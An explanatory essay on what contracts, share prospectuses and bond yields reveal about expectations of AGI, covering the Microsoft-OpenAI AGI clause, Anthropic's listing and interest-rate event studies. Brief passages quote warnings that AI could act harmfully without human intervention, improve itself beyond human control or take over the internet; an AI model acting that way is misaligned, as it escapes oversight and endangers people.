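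The Bank's Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of it was more likely to spread. Nvidia's investment in SSI is a simple example of circular financing, because SSI can return the money by buying Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's arrangements form a longer chain, in which SoftBank borrows to invest in OpenAI, OpenAI promises to rent computers from Oracle, and Oracle borrows to build the data centres. If investors stopped funding OpenAI before its revenue could cover what it has promised to pay, Oracle might not receive its rent, which would put Oracle's lenders at risk even though they have no contract with OpenAI.

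The Bank also thought that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and that they depended on AI producing the profits investors expected. This warning was about profits, which don't depend only on whether AGI arrives. Lenders could lose money even if AGI arrived on time, because competition could keep prices low. They could also be repaid in full without AGI if companies kept paying for coding agents.

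The collapse of Situational Awareness was a small example of what worries the Bank. Its banks could demand more collateral as soon as prices fell, and Citadel bought its shares at a discount within 36 hours, according to 龙. A half-built data centre would be much harder to sell quickly, particularly if the likely buyers had also borrowed to build data centres.

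## What do contracts and share prospectuses say about AGI?

Contracts and share prospectuses are better evidence of what a company expects than interviews are. A founder who names a date for AGI in an interview usually loses little if the date is wrong. Under a contract, money or rights change hands when a defined event happens, so both sides have a reason to bargain over the definition. Investors rely on a prospectus when they buy new shares, and in the United States they can sue if it misleads them. Both kinds of document are still biased, because lawyers draft them to avoid disputes and companies can keep important clauses secret.

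### Microsoft's rights after AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it gained access only to technology that fell short of AGI. TechRadar describes the original clause as rather vague and says only OpenAI could invoke it. On paper, OpenAI could have withheld its best models from Microsoft, its largest investor, by declaring them AGI.

An agreement in 2023 reportedly made the clause much harder to trigger. Simon Willison, a software developer who has traced the clause's history, quotes a December 2024 report in The Information. It said AGI would count as achieved under the contract only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This test has little to do with intelligence, because a dull chatbot could pass it by being profitable enough. It makes more sense as protection for Microsoft, since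 OpenAI couldn't shut Microsoft out until it could pay its own early investors in full.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts now had to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would also lose much less than before if the panel agreed. According to PPC Land, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would also stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.

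In *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, Nolan (2025) thought that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions. Microsoft secured rights to post-AGI models eight months after its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed claims of AGI, but he need not have changed his mind. The rights could be worth negotiating for even if AGI were unlikely. If losing access to the models would cost Microsoft $100 billion, and the chance of AGI before 2032 were only 3 percent, the old clause would still have an expected cost of $3 billion.

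Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause altogether in April 2026, as Field reported for The Verge in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. AI Productivity's *OpenAI and Microsoft Drop the AGI Clause, Restructure Their Partnership* describes what remains as a straightforward commercial partnership, in which Microsoft is still OpenAI's main cloud provider and gets its products first.

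OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than five months later, and its president said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, an official declaration would have gone to the panel, and revenue would have depended on the outcome. By September 2026, Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore discuss AGI more freely, and outsiders had less reason to treat its statements as a commitment.

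### Amazon's remaining $35 billion

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it immediately. Shortly before the announcement, The Information reported that the other $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a share listing, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). In its announcement, Amazon mentioned only "certain conditions".

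Amazon's later filings confirm half of the report. GeekWire found that Amazon can buy the remaining shares whenever it likes, but must buy them if OpenAI holds an initial public offering or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon would have five business days to buy the shares after a Mandatory Funding Event, but it blacked out the definition of that term. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, the public offering would have to come before 2029, and Amazon's obligation would end if the two companies' cloud partnership ended.

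The hidden milestone could be AGI, but it could equally be a revenue target or the completion of a data centre. Mentat, an anonymous website, quotes Altman as saying that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Read literally, this denial doesn't cover the reported Amazon clause, which would start a payment at AGI, whereas Microsoft's clause would have stopped some of its rights. Mentat is right that the filing doesn't support the AGI reading, but the filing doesn't rule it out either. Even if the milestone were AGI, it would be weak evidence of when Amazon expects AGI, because a listing could trigger the payment long before.

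### Which forecasts can get a company sued?

US law treats a prospectus more strictly than an interview. If an executive makes a false claim about AGI on a podcast to help sell shares, investors suing for fraud must prove that the executive knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. People who buy shares under a misleading registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, don't have to prove this. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Companies therefore try to control what their executives say while a sale is under way. When an interview with Google's founders appeared in *Playboy* just before the company's 2004 listing, Google reprinted it in the prospectus.

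A forecast isn't fraudulent just because it's wrong. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings. Microsoft could therefore be protected if it told its shareholders that it expected AGI in 2027, but Anthropic would not have been protected if it had said the same in its prospectus.

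Anthropic would still have had some defences. Courts have long accepted that specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that a sincerely held opinion isn't an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it.

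Vague optimism is safer still, because courts call it **puffery** and assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. Anthropic's founders wrote in their letter to shareholders that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself", and nobody could win a lawsuit by proving that false. But if the prospectus had promised powerful AI by early 2027 and the shares had collapsed in 2028, the investors' lawyers would have cited the date at the start of their complaint. A company that expects powerful AI next year therefore has good reason to leave the date out of its prospectus, so a missing date is only weak evidence that the company doubts the prediction.

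By contrast, companies have an incentive to warn of even unlikely dangers. Investors may sue over a danger that a company failed to mention, but are unlikely to sue over one that it listed and that never happened.

### Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called them the wildest in the history of share listings and counted 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. The risk factors for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400 words, so the length of such a section isn't necessarily due to fears for humanity.

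Anthropic's share prospectus includes some unusual warnings. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models might develop too quickly for its safety measures to keep up. The Chinese business site Huxiu counted nine risk factors on safety, six of which concern AI itself, including its use in weapons and cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement (*Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股*, 2026).

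The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that these warnings deserve more weight than Anthropic's earlier ones because a prospectus is a legal statement of what managers believe could go wrong. For the previous five years, talk of extinction had helped distinguish Anthropic from its rivals, with little downside for the company. This argument partly answers critics who consider all such warnings marketing. But listing a danger protects the company, so its lawyers would want it included whether "could" meant a 20 percent chance or one in a million.

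Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who worked through the filing at length in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He and Mills can both be right, because a sentence about extinction is startling in a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders have written elsewhere.

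Investors also have little use for an exact estimate of the risk of extinction, since no investment pays off if everyone dies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes weighing AI's promise and peril as a unique challenge for investors. They mainly need to price smaller disasters, such as governments restricting the whole industry after an accident at Anthropic or a rival.

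### Self-improvement, but no date

The filings reveal more about recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this the company's core business plan and telling investors that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, anyone buying the shares is paying for an attempt at something close to what many forecasters regard as the last step before AGI. His ten main points from the filing don't include a date for recursive self-improvement.

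The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining "advanced AI", rather than AGI, for humanity's long-term benefit. That term is broad enough to cover the models Anthropic already sells, so no one will need a panel of experts to decide whether the company has reached it.

The amendments came closest to giving a timeline. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amendment of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic stated in another amendment that it had met it. Either observed or expected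 acceleration can meet the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Between the two amendments, METR had estimated that Anthropic was *already* progressing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's statement was more cautious about the present. Perhaps its threshold requires more than a doubling, or its lawyers preferred an opinion about the future to a testable factual claim. The law may also have encouraged the change from "may" to "has". In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened.

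People at Anthropic have been far more specific in public. Jack Clark, a co-founder, gave a probability and a deadline in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) discusses at length how AI that builds its own successors could do enormous good but make it harder for people to stay in control.

| Date | Source | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
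| March 2025 | Anthropic's public forecast | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| May 2026 | Clark's interview | AI that fully trains its successor | Over 60 percent likely by the end of 2028 |
| September 2026 | Amodei's public warning | AI able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet | Possible within six to 12 months |
| 2 November 2026 | Prospectus amendment | Progress dramatically accelerated by AI | "Imminently", perhaps |
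| 10 November 2026 | Prospectus amendment | Progress dramatically accelerated by AI | Expected strongly enough to meet the threshold |

### $900 billion of computing

Anthropic's spending commitments to suppliers may be better evidence of what it expects than its written statements, because it has to pay for them. The October filing left the total blank, and readers who added up the individual commitments got different totals. Huxiu counted more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, while Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion. The first November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, and the amendment of 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion.

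Some of this money may not be spent. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) notes that about $213.8 billion of the earlier total is in deals that can be terminated or that depend on conditions. But the total also leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

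Whether Anthropic needs AGI to pay for its compute commitments depends partly on how much revenue they require. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first 12 months, this averages about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic spent 48 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. To keep to that share, it would need revenue of about $244 billion a year.

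Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so revenue would have to grow about 3.6-fold. That is a lot for such a large company, but revenue had grown twelvefold in the previous year and by 47 percent in the last quarter. An executive could sign the contracts on the basis of that growth, without expecting AGI.

Amodei has described the commitments as cautious. In December 2025 he said that Anthropic has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in, and that it plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. Its recent accounts are consistent with having ordered too little. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. This was a main reason it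 went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. But if demand falls short instead, some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI business, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors in its prospectus of more than 250 pages, or at most 15 percent, compared with 28 percent of Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX's risk factors also had to cover the ordinary dangers of launching rockets. Musk has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at around 20 percent, so it's hard to believe he is much less worried than Anthropic's founders. The difference probably reflects the two companies' lawyers and public images more than their views of the risk.

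SpaceX's filing also disclosed a deal relevant to Musk's forecasts. Smalera (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1* that Anthropic was reportedly renting computing power from Musk's AI company, xAI, for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. SpaceX collects this money whether or not anyone builds AGI, as long as Anthropic can pay.

In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. If he were confident that xAI could get there first and that the winner would take nearly everything, he would have a strong reason to keep the chips for his own researchers. Renting them to a leading rival suggests that he had more than xAI could use, or that he preferred a steady income to a slightly better chance of winning. He may also expect several companies to get there at about the same time. All of these explanations are consistent with his prediction,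 but the contract fits poorly with the idea that AGI is a race with one winner.

### The share sale

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong, and on 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The previous record for an IPO was SpaceX's $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

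Two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported that the banks had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. Seven companies also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a separate private sale. They paid the same $83 a share as everyone else, but they included suppliers such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which can expect to get some of the money back as sales.

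Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That was 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). A first-day rise of this size is ordinary, so it isn't strong evidence of confidence in AI. Banks tend to set the price of new shares a little low so that they sell, and since 1980 the average US listing has gained almost a fifth on its first day.

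The valuation of about $1.5 trillion can't show how much investors believe in AGI, because very different beliefs can lead to the same figure. Suppose an investor thinks AGI is a fantasy but expects Anthropic's revenue to grow sixfold to about $400 billion by 2031, with a quarter of it as profit. If the company is then worth 25 times its annual profit of $100 billion, it will be worth $2.5 trillion. An investor who wants a return of 11 percent a year would pay about $1.5 trillion for the company today.

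Another investor thinks competition will hold Anthropic back, making it worth only $600 billion without AGI, but sees a 10 percent chance that it will build AGI and be worth $9.6 trillion in today's money. This investor's expected value is also $1.5 trillion (90 percent of $600 billion plus 10 percent of $9.6 trillion). Both investors would pay $83 a share, so the price doesn't show which of them bought.

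The two beliefs also overlap, because an AI company with revenue of $400 billion would probably be doing work that now employs millions of people. Ruwitch (2026), in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, attributes the record sale to demand for AI and notes that it went ahead despite growing concern about a bubble. Anthropic's valuation kept falling relative to its revenue even as forecast dates for AGI moved closer. The company was worth about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, down from about 27 times in February.

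Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its shares began trading publicly nine days later, by which time buyers already knew about the threshold and the revenue. If the shares had been trading on 10 November, analysts might have learned more by checking whether the price jumped after the announcement.

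## Do market prices show that investors expect AGI soon?

Anthropic's share price can't show how soon investors expect AGI, but government bonds may be more useful. The US Treasury owes its lenders the same amount whichever company builds AGI. The interest lenders ask for depends partly on how rich they expect to be when they are repaid, and on whether they expect to be alive then.

### The interest-rate argument

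*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be very high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect AI to have killed everyone by then have no reason to save at all. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to offer more interest. Share prices are harder to interpret, because hopes of AGI might raise them while fears of extinction would lower them.

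Economists call the simplest version of this relationship the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption, or spending on goods and services. ρ (rho) measures how much people prefer to have things sooner, partly because they might die before they can enjoy their savings. θ (theta) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1.5, someone who becomes 1 percent richer values an extra dollar about 1.5 percent less.

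Suppose ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1.5. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 percent. If AGI raised growth to 10 percent, the rate would be 1 + 1.5 × 10 = 16 percent. Fear of extinction raises ρ, so a 1 percent chance each year that AI kills everyone would raise the 4 percent rate to about 5 percent. In a more extreme example from an earlier post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, growth of 30 percent a year and a θ of 1 give a real rate of 31 percent. No real rate in their data had gone above 5 percent.

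There is some evidence for both halves of the argument. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster economic growth. But the data cover only a few decades, and some earlier studies, which measured real rates differently, found a weak or negative relationship. The evidence about death comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in their future when they expect to die sooner, but they can't show how a bond market would react to a danger that nobody has experienced.

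At the end of 2022, the real yield on 30-year Treasury bonds was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was mispricing Treasury bonds alone by at least $1 trillion. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used similar reasoning to support the forecast in its title.

### Why a modest chance of AGI is hard to see

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone knows how fast consumption will grow. When they don't, the rate for the coming year is r = ρ − ln(E[e^(−θg)]), where E is the average over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. With a one-in-ten chance that growth will be 10 percent instead of 2 percent, that average is 0.9 × e^(−0.03) + 0.1 × e^(−0.15), or about 0.959, and the interest rate is about 5.1 percent. This is slightly less than 5.2 percent, the weighted average of the 4 percent and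 16 percent rates, because an extra dollar is worth more to people in the slow-growth future, so that future counts for more.

A one-in-ten chance of growth five times faster than normal adds only about 1.1 percentage points to the interest rate. Ordinary economic news can easily move rates that much within a year. Nobody knows the right values of ρ and θ either. Lowering θ from 1.5 to 1 cuts the rate without AGI from 4 percent to 3, a change about as large as the effect of that one-in-ten chance.

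The effect on long-term bonds can be even smaller. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that, before a 30-year bond repays, AI either kills everyone or makes everyone so rich that money hardly matters. The repayment would be worthless in either case, so the bond's price would fall by about a tenth. Spread over 30 years, that is an extra 0.35 percentage points of interest a year. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

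| Chance that the repayment becomes worthless | Added to the 10-year real yield | Added to the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25 percent | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50 percent | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A milder change, such as growth of 10 percent a year, would raise bond yields less, because the repayment would still be worth something. If investors saw only a small chance of AGI, the effect on yields could therefore be too small to notice, but a large chance of an AGI that quickly made savings pointless would raise yields noticeably.

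### What current yields rule out

On 4 December 2026 the ten-year Treasury yield was 5.01 percent. Investors expected inflation of about 2.11 percent a year, which left a real yield of 2.90 percent (Vizer 2026, *10-Year Treasury Yield History*). During 2022 the ten-year real yield rose from below minus 1 percent to 1.6 percent at the end of the year.

If AI caused the whole 1.3-point rise in the ten-year real yield since the end of 2022, the rise would correspond to roughly a 12 percent chance that the repayment becomes worthless within ten years, or a larger chance of something milder. Forecasters on Metaculus think AGI is as likely as not by April 2030. If bond investors agreed, and also thought that AGI would soon bring either extinction or unlimited wealth, the yield would be about seven points higher than without AGI. A yield of 2.9 percent would then require a yield without AGI of around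 minus 4 percent, so investors evidently don't hold both beliefs.

Investors could still expect AGI by 2030, because a system could meet OpenAI's definition, or pass the Metaculus tests, without transforming the economy at once. If companies adopted it slowly and growth rose only from 2 to 3 percent, the Ramsey rule with a θ of 1.5 would predict a rise in interest rates of 1.5 points, close to the actual rise since 2022. The effect on rates also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede that rates need not rise if AI keeps inventing products that people badly want, because extra money would then stay valuable however rich they became. Rates also need not rise if people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours.

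AI is only one of many possible reasons for the recent increase. Vizer calculates that the ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.90 percentage points over the past year, all of it from the real yield. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) had found much the same in September for the rise since February. Higher expected inflation therefore can't directly explain the increase, but it could still have contributed indirectly, because central banks can raise real rates to fight inflation. *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, in three models, expectations about future short-term rates account for much of the year's rise. Those rates depend heavily on the Federal Reserve.

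Government borrowing can also raise interest rates, whatever lenders think about AI, because a government that wants to borrow more usually has to offer a higher rate. Other policies can lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite an argument by Stephen Miran, then a Federal Reserve governor, that higher tariffs were lowering the natural rate of interest, the real rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows.

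Even the part of the rise in interest rates that AI did cause may have little to do with AGI, because it could have happened if investors expected only good office software. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which competes with other borrowing and pushes rates up. A Reuters columnist thought long-term bond markets might finally be adjusting to the latest AI spending plans, although inflation driven by oil prices had made the move larger. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* adds that people who feel richer because of AI spend more, which also pushes rates up.

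### What happens to yields when a new model comes out?

An event study avoids some of these problems by testing whether prices moved unusually around dated events. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and again from 30 before to 30 after.

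Long-term yields fell. In the longer window, yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because companies often let outsiders test a model early. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so investors were paying more for Treasury bonds. An MIT Sloan article on an earlier version of the study mistakenly reported that bond prices had fallen.

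To test whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random trading days, each with as many days in each calendar year as there were real releases. For ten-year bonds in the shorter window, fewer than 1 percent of these sets produced a change as unusual as the real one. But Andrews and Farboodi had tested many kinds of bond, which made a chance finding more likely. After they corrected for this, the probability of a result this unusual arising by chance was about 4 percent for the shorter window and 13 percent for the longer one, so only the shorter window met the usual 5 percent standard. A different test, which kept the release dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days, gave weaker results: 8 percent for the shorter window and 15 percent for the longer one.

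They also checked whether each release had made AGI seem closer. The Metaculus median moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group, which makes coincidence less likely, though not by much with so few events. The direction of the result stayed the same when they dropped any one, two or three releases, but dropping some pairs or trios made it statistically insignificant. This check matters because GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which moved bond markets far more than any chatbot release did.

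*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added **open-weight** models, which Andrews and Farboodi had mostly left out. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, while a closed model runs only on computers its developer controls. The study covers 24 closed and 23 open models, with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release. Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases, much as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero.

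Björkegren also ran placebo tests, comparing each group of releases with 5,000 sets of random business days. To test the gap between open and closed models, he randomly reassigned the real release dates to the two groups. The gap was larger than chance would usually produce. The evidence for a rise around open models was weaker, because when he used the median change instead of a regression, most of the rise was within the range that random dates produced.

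Andrews and Farboodi found that the effect depended on whether a release made AGI seem closer, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that did and those that didn't, or between stronger and weaker models. It would be odd for investors worried or excited about AGI to care more about a model's licence than about its abilities.

Both studies assume that releases don't systematically coincide with other news that moves bonds. This is hard to guarantee when the releases are so close together. Sixteen of Andrews and Farboodi's 30 dates fall in 2025, and each window extends 30 trading days on either side of a date, so an average trading day that year belonged to nearly four windows. Their method can separate the overlapping effects only by assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up.

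A single episode is even less informative. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63 percent on 6 November 2026, the day after METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, to 2.92 percent on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Chow and colleagues would predict a rise, and this one was nearly three times the size of the typical fall in the event studies. But yields move this much for many reasons, and nobody can tell from one ten-day period whether bond traders noticed METR's report.

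### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

On the simplest reading, a fall in yields each time a company released a better model means that investors became less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, with a θ of 2, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by about 0.1 percentage points. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No".

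These changes look implausible when added up. Over 30 releases, they imply that the yearly chance investors gave to an extreme outcome fell by 2.9 percentage points. Unless other news raised it between releases, investors must have put that chance at 2.9 percent or more when ChatGPT came out. That alone would have added about 2.9 percentage points to real yields, but the ten-year real yield was only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022.

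Real yields could also be low with AGI imminent if investors expect faster growth but think most of the gains will go to other people. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people who determine the price of safe bonds lose out. In the earlier example, if the economy grows by 10 percent a year but these bond buyers expect no growth in their own consumption, the real rate is 1 + 1.5 × 0 = 1 percent, instead of 16.

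Chow and colleagues considered this objection in 2023 and thought it was overstated. Asset prices depend more on the rich than on the poor, so if a small group were about to become extremely wealthy, its reluctance to save would still push rates up. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30 percent a year without most people benefiting. Their reply is weaker if the newly rich keep saving. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Ricardo Caballero in which AI's gains go mainly to wealthy households that save a larger share of their money as they get richer, which lowers rates. Theory alone can't settle the matter. Blockworks notes that Maresca has also written a paper predicting higher rates, because people will rush to buy a share of AI's future income before their own labour loses its value.

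The explanation may also have more to do with the government's finances than with savers. Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes Treasury bonds safer. If productivity growth were 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue, but its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, and they estimate that an extra 0.1 points would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion. Investors who expected AI to speed up growth would then accept a lower yield. But if Treasuries were becoming safer, the cost of insuring them against default should also fall, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of this.

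Björkegren's result fits the explanation about who gains somewhat better than the others. Profits from a closed model go mainly to its developer, while an open model lets any company use the technology cheaply. Investors might therefore expect open models to spread growth more widely, which would raise yields. He mentions this as one of several possibilities. Another is that companies borrow more to build their own systems when a good open model appears.

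None of these theories easily explains why yields fell around releases that brought AGI closer but didn't rise around disappointing ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were good news by a broader measure, since forecasters became slightly more confident of human-level AI before 2040. In the 2026 version they conclude only that investors "take seriously the possibility" of transformative AI. That is reasonable, given that nobody fully understands why the market reacts to AI news as it does, but it is a much weaker claim than that investors expect AGI soon.

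### AI shares as insurance

Shares react to AI releases more as one would expect. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorted US companies by how closely their share prices had recently moved with AI. In the three trading days around 29 major releases, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by about 1.1 percent. Andrews and Farboodi saw no clear effect on Nvidia or on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, but gains and losses at different companies could easily cancel out in a broad index.

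High prices for AI shares can reflect fear as well as optimism. People pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back because they would badly need the money after a fire. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to AI shares. In its model, a "singularity", meaning a sudden leap in AI, makes the economy 50 percent larger but halves the typical investor's share of it, so the investor has 0.5 × 1.5 = 75 percent as much to spend as before. The founders and early backers of AI companies take the rest, and ordinary investors can't buy their stakes.

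Ordinary investors can buy AI shares on the stock market. In the model, dividends on these shares more than triple in a singularity, while dividends on other shares rise by only 20 percent. The singularity also leaves investors 25 percent poorer, so an extra dollar is worth more to them. Given the model's assumption about how much they dislike losses, it is worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2 times, as much as before. If the singularity instead made them 50 percent richer, an extra dollar would be worth only a fifth as much as before.

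| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10.4 times dividends | 9.8 times dividends |
| 0.5 percent | 15.5 times dividends | 11.1 times dividends |
| 1 percent | 26.5 times dividends | 13.3 times dividends |

The figures assume that a singularity never kills everyone. If one in five did, AI shares in the last row would be worth only 20.5 times their dividends, because the shares insure only investors who survive. Even with no chance of extinction, investors in this model expect a singularity to make them worse off, yet they pay twice as much for AI shares as for others. They also expect to wait about a century for it, since its yearly chance is 1 percent. Investors could therefore value AI shares highly even if they expect AGI to be distant and bad for them.

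AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of this paper and repeatedly revised it, using an outline and a set of tests from Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen admits in the preface that one proposition is incorrect as stated and that the agents missed important earlier work, including Andrews and Farboodi's. That proposition concerns when investors would want to block AI development, and the prices in the table don't depend on it. The prices do follow from the model's equations, but the size of the premium depends on assumptions about things nobody has measured, such as how much ordinary investors would lose. The model therefore shows that fear could make AI shares expensive, but not how much of their actual price comes from fear.

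### Could bond investors simply be wrong?

A low real yield is good evidence against imminent, transformative AGI only if bond investors have considered the possibility. Many probably haven't. Banks, insurers and foreign central banks hold Treasuries because they are safe and easy to sell, or because regulations encourage it. Better-informed investors can correct a wrong price, but here they have little incentive. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2030 can bet against Treasury bonds, but gains little unless other investors become convinced while money still matters.

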